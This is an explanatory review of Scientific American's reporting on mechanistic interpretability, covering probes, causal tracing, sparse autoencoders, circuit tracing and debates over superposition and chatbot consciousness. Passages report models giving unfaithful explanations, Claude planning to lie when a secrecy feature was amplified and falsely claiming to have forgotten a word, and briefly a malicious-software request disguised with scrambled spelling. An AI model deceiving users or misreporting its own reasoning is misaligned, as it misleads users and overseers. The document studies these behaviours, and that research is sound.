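# Scientific American's reporting on mechanistic interpretability and the AI black box

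## What has Scientific American published about the inside of AI models?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the computations inside it. Much of the work concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Scientific American has covered the field since 2023, mostly in articles on other subjects, such as the unexpected abilities of chatbots or the possibility that one of them is conscious.

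### What training leaves behind

Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, and the procedure sets the network's internal numbers. George Musser, a contributing editor of the magazine, reported in *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* (2023) that the code engineers write for an LLM "fills just a few screens".

An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation. For example, if a neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.3 receives the numbers 2 and 1, the total is 1.0 − 0.3, so its activation is 0.7. A neighbouring neuron with weights −1 and 0.4 receives the same two numbers. Its total is −1.6, so its activation is 0. Neurons working side by side form a layer, and their activations make a list of numbers, or vector, here (0.7, 0), which becomes the input to the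 next layer. The four weights are parameters, the values that training adjusts.

In an LLM, the inputs stand for pieces of text, and the last layer produces a score for every piece that might come next. Given "The cat sat on the", an untrained network is as likely to favour "Tuesday" as "mat". Training compares the guess with the word that actually followed and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more likely, so that 0.5 might become 0.501. After enough repetitions over a large part of the internet's text, the scores are good. Anyone who has the parameters can then recompute every activation exactly, but still won't know what an activation of 0.7 stands for or why a parameter of 0.501 worked better than 0.5.

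A patient person could work out how a model with four parameters behaves, but LLMs have far more. Matthew Hutson, a freelance science writer, wrote in *How Does ChatGPT Think?* (2024) that an LLM can have up to hundreds of billions of parameters. In *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard, then the magazine's senior writer for technology, wrote of more than a trillion internal connections.

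The most common comparison is with gardening. Béchard likened training an LLM to laying out an immense garden and letting nature take over. Alex Cloud, a research fellow at Anthropic, told Emma Hasson for *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* (2025) that "growing" or "cultivating" describes training better than "designing" or "building" does. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a computer scientist at Harvard, used the example of a tomato plant, which you can water and weed around without knowing how it works. The comparison fits training better than it fits studying the trained network, because researchers can read the exact state of every part of a network and run it again a million times, which no botanist can do with a tomato plant. That is why David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern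 University, told Hutson that they can do experiments "neuroscientists would only dream of".

A black box usually means a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings nobody understands. *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box*, a computer scientist's essay that Scientific American reprinted from the online publication The Conversation, uses the term differently, for systems whose makers hide the model or the training data, often to protect intellectual property. The essay calls a system that is fully open to inspection a "glass box", but acknowledges that researchers sometimes call parts of a glass box black too, because they do not fully understand how the algorithms work. A law could end the secrecy, but it would not help anyone understand the systems. Musser and Hutson both discuss OpenAI's secrecy near the end of their articles, and a reader could easily conclude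 that disclosure would solve the problem they began with.

Some researchers doubt that the black box problem is serious. Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, told Davide Castelvecchi for *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how brains work. Joel Dudley, who helped build a disease-predicting network at Mount Sinai in New York, said in *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* (2017) that "a huge number of drugs we give are black boxes" too, and that he would settle for proof of safety in clinical trials. Castelvecchi's opening story is a good reason for caution about relying on such tests. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer a Humvee, and it drove well until it came to a bridge and swerved. The network had been steering by the grassy edges of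 the road, so its earlier success didn't show how it would drive where there was no grass.

Researchers disagree about whether "black box" is still a fair description in late 2026. They had largely given up on reading neurons one at a time because so many looked polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field had misread this evidence, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.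 But according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how millions of them together produce one answer, so the magazine's basic description may have held up better than its details.

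### Interpretability, explainable AI and asking the model

Explainable AI, an older and broader field than mechanistic interpretability, has standard tools for explaining why a network labelled a photograph "cat". Some find the parts of the image that mattered. In the 2017 article, David Gunning, who managed a research programme on the subject at the US defence agency DARPA, described an "observer approach", in which researchers experiment on the system from outside to infer its behaviour. For instance, they might cut up the picture and feed the network the tail, paws and fur one at a time. Another tool is a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions that gives nearly the same answers as the network. Hutson mentions using such tools to show why an AI recommended a prisoner's parole or arrived at a medical diagnosis.

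Tools of this kind relate a network's inputs to its outputs without examining what happens in between. A decision tree based on whiskers and pointed ears might match the network's answers on almost every photograph even if the network was relying on the sofa in the background.

Mechanistic interpretability studies the middle of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by a large group led by Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, says the field aims to understand the computational mechanisms underlying a network's capabilities "in order to accomplish concrete scientific and engineering goals". For the cat, that would mean finding the neurons, or patterns across neurons, that respond to ears, following their activations forward to the "cat" score, and switching them off to check that the score falls. The last step matters most because a pattern can accompany an answer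 without helping to produce it.

Scientific American described an early version of this idea in 2017 as the surgical approach. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who was working on it, told the magazine that it allowed researchers to see inside the system's "brain". He also recognized that no human could make sense of a complete account, which would trace the firing of every node in the network. Any explanation a person can follow therefore leaves something out, and someone has to show that the omitted part doesn't matter.

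The articles use different terms. In 2023, Musser used "mechanistic interpretability" as the name of a fast-growing field. A year later, Hutson classed all the research as explainable AI, including Anthropic's work on single neurons, and did not use the newer term. Quanta Magazine made a more helpful distinction between researchers who watch how a model responds to different prompts, as a behavioural psychologist would, and those who examine its internals, as a neuroscientist would.

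Hutson described why asking a chatbot to explain its own answers is unreliable. Sam Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, and his colleagues gave language models a series of multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A, then a test question. One test question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the 18" was a plausible sentence. Without the earlier questions, the model correctly identified Rooney as a soccer player and the 18 as the 18-yard box, and chose B, "plausible". With them, it chose A, "implausible", and explained that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern of As that had influenced their answers.

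Béchard reported a similar mismatch between how Claude said it did arithmetic and what researchers found inside the model. A model's explanation of its answer is produced by the same network in the same way as the answer itself. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Hutson that such explanations can still be useful if users are as wary of them as they would be of a person's. An explanation can't be used to verify itself, but researchers might be able to check it with a method that reads the network's activations.

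### The articles

Castelvecchi's article and the unreprinted one from 2017 belong to a period when the networks in question mostly sorted images, steered vehicles or predicted illness. The comparison with neuroscience was already in place: Castelvecchi wrote of researchers opening up the black box and doing the equivalent of neuroscience on the networks inside. After ChatGPT the subject changed from classifiers to language models. Musser discussed his feature's theme with Sophie Bushwick, the magazine's technology editor, in the podcast *Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities?* (2023), and Béchard's article had a companion podcast, *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness* (2025). The philosopher Marcus Arvan supplied a hostile view in an opinion piece, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). From 2023 to 2025 the main items were these:

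| Title | Author or speakers | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How AI Knows Things No One Told It | George Musser | May 2023 | Feature, the magazine's own reporting |
| Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities? | Sophie Bushwick, George Musser | 2023 | Podcast |
| How Does ChatGPT Think? | Matthew Hutson | Nature, 14 May 2024; special edition, 2025 | Reprint from Nature |
| AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals | Marcus Arvan | 27 January 2025 | Opinion |
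| Can a Chatbot be Conscious? | Deni Ellis Béchard | Summer 2025 | The magazine's own reporting |
| Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness | Deni Ellis Béchard | Summer 2025 | Podcast |
| Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning | Emma R. Hasson | Online late summer 2025; print November 2025 | Short news item, own reporting |

The magazine reprinted a second essay from The Conversation, *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*. Its author argues that trust depends on being able to predict behaviour, and that people cannot predict the behaviour of systems with trillions of parameters. Neither essay describes a method for looking inside a model.

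Three of the seven items in the table are the magazine's own written reporting, and each discusses interpretability as part of another subject. Musser wanted to know how chatbots do things nobody trained them to do. Béchard's headline mentions Anthropic's interpretability research, but his subject is consciousness. Hasson's item is about traits that pass from one model to another through training data. Only Hutson's piece, which came from Nature, sets out to survey the methods, their results and the objections to them.

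None of these articles is about either of Anthropic's two best-known later advances. In May 2024 the company reported that it had extracted millions of recognisable concepts from the activations of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In March 2025 it published a method called circuit tracing, which maps how such concepts influence one another as the model produces an answer. Only Arvan's piece mentions the 2024 work. He cites Anthropic's claim to have "mapped the mind" of an LLM and rejects it in the next sentence, without explaining how Anthropic obtained the result.

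In September 2026, a dozen headlines on Scientific American's artificial intelligence page dealt with mathematical proofs, regulation, independent auditors and an "AI kill switch". None mentioned interpretability, though a dozen headlines are a small sample of a year's output. Interpretability research continued that year. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, starts from the distinction between processing that people can consciously access and processing they cannot. Cammarata's essay drew wide attention in the autumn.

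### Ownership and reprints

Scientific American is "a division of Springer Nature America, Inc.", according to the copyright line for Musser's feature. Springer Nature also publishes the journal Nature, whose news staff commission journalism separately from the research papers. Scientific American often republishes this journalism with a notice that it is "reproduced with permission", as it did with Castelvecchi's and Hutson's articles.

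An article that Scientific American republished shows less about its editorial judgment than one it commissioned. An editor who commissions a feature helps decide what the story is, challenges the writer on weak claims and is responsible for the checking. Nature did that work for Hutson's article. Scientific American later decided only that the finished piece was good enough, and close enough to its readers' interests, to run again. It chose the article twice, once for its website and once for a special edition, which suggests that it valued the article. But this is weak evidence that its editors would have picked the same studies or quoted the same sceptics.

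Opinion pieces are even weaker evidence of how the magazine itself understood the field. Arvan's article ends with a notice that its views are "not necessarily those of Scientific American", so his verdict on Anthropic's research is his own. The articles by Musser, Béchard and Hasson are better evidence.

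## How did it explain the first methods for reading a model's internal states?

### The Othello board

Musser's 2023 feature for Scientific American described the probe, a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from another model's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal devised the technique in 2016. Kenneth Li, a doctoral student at Harvard, and his colleagues used it on a small copy of the GPT network that they had trained on millions of games of Othello. In Othello, players place black and white pieces on a grid and turn over each other's pieces. The network received only the moves, as text.

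To build a probe, researchers record the network's activations at many points in many games. They know the board at each point, so they can train the probe to predict from the activations whether a given square is black, white or empty. If the probe also predicts the squares correctly in new games, the activations must contain that information. Li's team recovered the board this way.

The researchers still had to show that the network used its internal representation of the board, so they ran the probe in reverse. They altered the activations until a black piece read as a white one, and the network's moves changed to match the altered board. Musser also described a study of networks that played a text adventure, in which a probe could track who held a key. He didn't mention a similar edit in that study, so readers couldn't tell whether those networks used the information the probe had found.

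Musser wrote that the model "became a nearly perfect player". Describing the same experiment a year later, Hutson wrote that the model had learned to predict the likely next moves. Hutson's wording is closer to what the training rewarded, which was predicting moves, and a network can do that without being able to beat the players.

Musser added that the board appeared in the network "in a convoluted form". That was a fair report of Li's result, but by October 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues had shown that the encoding was simple when described in different terms. Li's team had asked whether each square was black or white. Nanda's team asked whether it held a piece belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, could detect this. Colour is harder for such a probe to detect because "mine"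 means black on one turn and white on the next, so the probe would also have to account for whose turn it was.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) drew attention to this exchange because Li's result had looked like a counterexample to the popular idea that networks represent concepts as directions, or fixed combinations of activations. Anthropic's later methods depend on that idea.

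### Causal tracing

Hutson's main example of a method for finding where an answer comes from was causal tracing, which David Bau and his colleagues developed. They give a model the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it answers "basketball". Then they replace the name with "blah blah blah", and it answers something else. They run the second prompt again while copying in some of the activations from the first, trying different parts of the network until "basketball" comes back. If copying one layer's activations restores the answer and copying another's doesn't, the first layer was carrying information about Jordan that the model needed to answer correctly.

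Bau's team also changed facts stored in the model by adjusting specific parameters. Hutson reported that the edits didn't affect facts about other athletes and still worked when someone rephrased the question, which suggests that the edits changed more than the response to one wording.

Peter Hase, a computer scientist at Anthropic, told Hutson that causal tracing was informative but not the whole story. His own work had shown that edits to layers that the tracing had not picked out could also change a model's response. Researchers had not expected this, and tracing a fact would seem a natural way to choose where to edit it. A successful edit to a layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

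Hutson wrote that tracing lets researchers see which areas are "crucial" for a response, which is slightly too strong. Restoring some activations shows that they are enough to bring the answer back in that experiment, but not that the model couldn't produce it another way. He did, however, give Hase's objection directly after the method, so readers could take it into account.

### Dictionary learning

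Researchers who use probes or causal tracing must decide beforehand what to look for, such as a square on a board or a fact about an athlete. Hutson contrasted this "top-down" work with a "bottom-up" approach that starts from the neurons and asks what they represent. The bottom-up approach had gone badly. Hutson mentioned that OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model, GPT-2, but he did not give the result. According to Cammarata, who started the project, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to websites.

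The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping the concepts' representations. For example, a layer with two neurons might have to represent three concepts. Korean text activates only the first neuron, giving the vector (1, 0). HTTP requests activate only the second, giving (0, 1), and dialogue activates both, giving (0.6, 0.8). Both neurons are polysemantic, but each concept still has its own direction.

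The drawback is that different inputs can produce the same values. Dialogue at strength 2 gives (1.2, 1.6), and so does a mixture of Korean at strength 1.2 and an HTTP request at strength 1.6. The network can still work if such mixtures are rare, which is why the theory requires features, the patterns that correspond to single concepts, to be sparse, with only a few active at any moment.

Dictionary learning tries to recover the features when all anyone has is a large collection of vectors like (1.2, 1.6). Anthropic's tool for this was a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network trained on the activations of the first. It has two parts:

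- The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present. For feature i it computes fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ), where x is the vector of activations, wᵢ is a set of weights and cᵢ is a constant.
- The decoder tries to rebuild the vector from those strengths. It computes x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is another constant, which is zero in this example.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible. If every direction has length 1, the loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity matters. With λ = 0.1, here are three ways to describe (1.2, 1.6):

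| Active features | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| Korean at 1.2 and HTTP at 1.6 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Dialogue at 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The error term rules out a description with no active features, and the penalty favours one active feature over two. An encoder can produce the best answer if the dialogue feature has weights of 2.5 and 2.5 and a constant of −5, since 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. If the Korean weights are 1 and −1 and the HTTP weights are −1.5 and 1, with no constants, their totals are −0.4 and −0.2. Both are negative, so both features stay at zero. The autoencoder never receives these labels. People or another language model name each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

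Hutson explained none of this. He reported that Anthropic had studied a "toy" model with a single layer, found that each of its 512 neurons was polysemantic, and shown that 4,096 "virtual neurons", each responding to just one concept, could describe their behaviour. "Virtual neuron" is a good plain name for a feature. But Bricken and colleagues chose the number 4,096. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, using 8 billion samples of activations, and picked one with 4,096 for close study. Hutson wrote that the researchers had reached their finding by mapping when each neuron was activated, which makes 4,096 sound like something they had counted.

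The researchers were also more cautious than the article. They called many neurons polysemantic, rather than all, and described the features as "relatively interpretable". Hutson wrote that thousands of virtual neurons were "embedded" in the 512 real ones, but the paper leaves open whether a model is really composed of features or whether they are only a convenient description after the fact. The researchers thought their results made the first possibility more likely.

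Hase told Hutson that the work was "really exciting and promising". Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University, whose method for detecting lies was top-down, thought it was valuable but less suited to explaining the more sophisticated aspects of AI behaviour. The article compares studying a toy model to studying fruit flies to understand humans.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

A week after Hutson's article first appeared, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported using sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. They recorded activations halfway through the model and trained three autoencoders on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a piece of text, and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65%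 of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated in a sample of 10 million pieces of text, so only roughly 12 million of the often-quoted 34 million features activated at all in that sample.

One feature activated on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. To test whether the feature affected behaviour, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version altered in this way, which it called Golden Gate Claude.

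In an experiment similar to the Michael Jordan example, Sonnet was asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it answered Sacramento. Templeton and colleagues switched off the active features one by one to see which mattered most to that answer. The top five represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible intermediate steps. Causal tracing could have shown which layers mattered, but not that they represented "California". The researchers admitted that the example was "somewhat cherry-picked", and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps. Anthropic worked on the same problem in 2025 with circuit tracing.

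The dictionary also contained features related to deception and bias. When the researchers amplified a feature for secrecy, Claude's "thinking out loud" included a plan to lie to the user. When they amplified one for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. In a third test, they asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have done so. Amplifying a feature for inner conflict made it reveal the word and explain that it could not forget.

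The researchers said there was much they didn't know. A feature that responds to lies might be active when a model reads a novel about a liar, and they warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The dictionary of features was also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They thought the full set was probably orders of magnitude larger than what they had found, and that extracting the rest with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

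They also had no independent way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. Low reconstruction error and few active features are only proxies for how understandable a dictionary is. The dictionary's contents also changed with its size. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites later work by Leask and colleagues for the more general problem that such features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity. This weakens Hutson's picture of virtual neurons that each have one fixed job.

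The special-edition reprint of Hutson's article came later, apparently in March 2025 judging by its reference number, ten months after the Sonnet paper. The text still ends its account of dictionary learning with the toy model and Zou's reservation, and describes GPT-4 as one of OpenAI's most recent models. An added sentence could have told readers that Anthropic had since tried the method on a commercial model. Zou's reservation would still have partly applied, because finding a feature for secrecy falls far short of explaining why a model keeps a secret.

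### The dispute over superposition

Dictionary learning takes a lot of resources and is worth using only if neurons are hard to read directly. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that they mostly aren't hard to read. He had earlier helped build the case for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, were studying an image network called InceptionV1 when they found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he has never seen another example.

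He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. If a shortage of neurons had made the original hard to interpret, the new version should have been hard to interpret too. He thinks most apparent polysemanticity in language models comes from neurons whose function has broadened, like one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". He estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately.

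Bricken and colleagues had already pointed out in Anthropic's 2023 paper that superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. They imagined a network with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs that each require a different next word. If the neuron responds to just one input, the network's average loss is about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated inputs, even without superposition. Evidence against superposition is therefore not enough to show that each neuron responds to only one kind of input.

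Potts dismissed the essay as a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Hilton, who gave the estimate of less than 0.01%, objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, provided some of the missing evidence from tests on a larger Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues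 concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The 92.2% figure came from a single model. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 others in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still had to keep about twenty times as many as the smallest for each piece of text.

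Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a single function for a neuron. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as the neuron for cats and cars, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

Potts's criticism was stronger in October, before Goodfire published measurements. Hilton's criticism is harder to answer with such measurements, because even the best of them concern single neurons, and his estimate was about the whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, still gives superposition as a reason neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

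## How did it report the 2025 research on Claude?

### A conversation about consciousness

In *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness*, Scientific American's companion podcast, Béchard described how his article on Claude 4 began. Late one night, when he had nothing to do, he asked several chatbots whether they were conscious. Most answered no, but Claude said it was "genuinely uncertain", and the conversation lasted about an hour. Most of the article is about whether to believe what Claude told him.

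Claude's strangest remarks were about time. It wrote that its earlier exchanges with Béchard didn't feel like memories, and it compared the conversation to a book whose pages are all visible at once. This describes an LLM fairly well, because the network can draw on the whole conversation each time it produces a word. But Claude could have learned that description from texts about LLMs, just as a person can explain what the liver does without feeling it work.

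Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Scientific American that a chat with Claude is a conversation between two characters, one of them written by the model. The model can play a Parisian for someone practising French, or a machine wondering about its own mind. According to Batson, it bases the machine character partly on robots, science fiction and news articles about ChatGPT. He thought that no conversation could settle whether the model was conscious, and neither he nor his colleague Jack Lindsey was convinced that it was.

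Béchard gave some evidence for Batson's explanation, but only in the podcast. ChatGPT had told him that it wasn't conscious. He accepted this but still asked how it experienced things, and it described "discrete moments of awareness" in almost the same language as Claude. He concluded that the two models had probably learned from the same kind of text.

Anthropic's system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation, told it to treat its own consciousness as an open question. OpenAI's published guidelines were similar, but the company admitted that its models often ignored them and flatly denied being conscious. The difference between the two chatbots' answers may therefore show only that Claude followed its instructions better on this point.

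Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, argued in the article that Anthropic and OpenAI make people more likely to believe in conscious chatbots just by raising the question. He said people readily see minds in anything that uses language, but not in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Béchard also reported that Kyle Fish, Anthropic's AI welfare researcher, estimated a roughly 15% chance that Claude has some consciousness. Seth's criticism applies to Fish and to the article itself, which gives Claude's reflections a lot of space and ends with the question of whether we have "witnessed the first glimmer of machine awareness". His point explains why people might believe too easily that chatbots are conscious, but it doesn't settle whether that belief is wrong.

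The article's answer to the problem is to look inside the model. In the podcast, Béchard said that researchers would be able to see a "consciousness feature" light up. That alone would show very little, since the feature would presumably also light up while Claude summarised an essay by Descartes. Comparing a model's description of its own processing with the processing itself is more useful, and the article contains one such comparison. Béchard wrote that the way Claude did simple maths "in no way resembled" what people learn at school, although Claude gave a textbook explanation when asked. He didn't name the method, the paper or the sum.

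### Circuit tracing

The finding comes from two papers that Anthropic published on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic had released the previous October. So the arithmetic result was about an older and smaller model than the Claude 4 in Béchard's headline.

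Dictionary learning had given researchers long lists of features but had not shown how one feature leads to another. Circuit tracing shows this in three steps.

The first is to build a replacement model. An LLM alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder receives what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, so its features do the neurons' work. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one. The predicted output of layer n is

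ŷₙ = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ

where aₖ lists the activations of the features in layer k, and Wₖₙ holds the weights from those features to layer n. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, much as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

The second step is to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The researchers add a correction, called an error node, wherever the replacement model's output differs from Claude's. They also copy Claude's attention patterns and hold them fixed. On that prompt, the corrected model then gives exactly the same output as Claude, and one feature's contribution to another is simply its activation times the weight between them. For example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin" contributes 2 to it. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.5 and another feature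 contributes −0.5, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 3.

The graph shows features as points and contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least important parts. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the points and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

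The third step is to test the graph on Claude itself. The graph is only a hypothesis about Claude, because it describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer in a different way. The researchers suppress a group of features in Claude and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### 36 + 59

When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found several paths running in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and they activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

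The researchers then suppressed the features for the final 6, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit matched that of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warned against reading too much into the exact digits. Both results still fit the idea of separate paths, since disrupting one left the other's contribution intact.

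When asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it produced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learns to do arithmetic in a separate process that rewards only the right answer, so nothing in training forces its explanation to match its method.

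Béchard's "in no way" is too strong. Haiku had memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, and the researchers described the rest of its strategy as "a bit different" from the usual human methods. They also found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was active when nobody had asked for a sum, such as when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume's year, 1995, is 36 more than 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped in a feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

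One false account doesn't show that Claude is always wrong about itself, but it was enough for the article's purpose.

### Rhymes, Dallas and the limits of the method

Two other results received more attention. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so Haiku may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans.

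Haiku also completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". This goes further than the similar 2024 experiment on Kobe Bryant, because the graph's arrows show how the intermediate ideas are connected. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both reasoning in two steps and partly relying on a memorised association.

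These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An experienced researcher usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, said the work took a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words.

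Attention is the most serious gap. The method copies the model's attention patterns, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose B, 1945, but the graph showed little more than that B was the option marked as correct, without showing how the model identified the right answer. Error nodes are another gap. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost everything in the relevant part of the graph was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

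The replacement model is also only a rough copy. The researchers tested an uncorrected version against a small research model with 18 layers, using prompts that the small model got right with less than 80% confidence. The two models chose the same next word half the time. The corrected version matches the original perfectly on the prompt it was corrected for, but it may still use a different mechanism. When the researchers made the same change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in the layers after that.

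### Time and Fortune

Time and Fortune both reported on the papers the week they appeared, and described the research much more directly than Béchard did. Perrigo, in *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, explained in Time what features and circuits were and how the researchers had tested the rhyme by suppressing "rabbit". Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, named the cross-layer transcoder in Fortune and explained that it was a separate model that only approximated Claude and couldn't capture attention.

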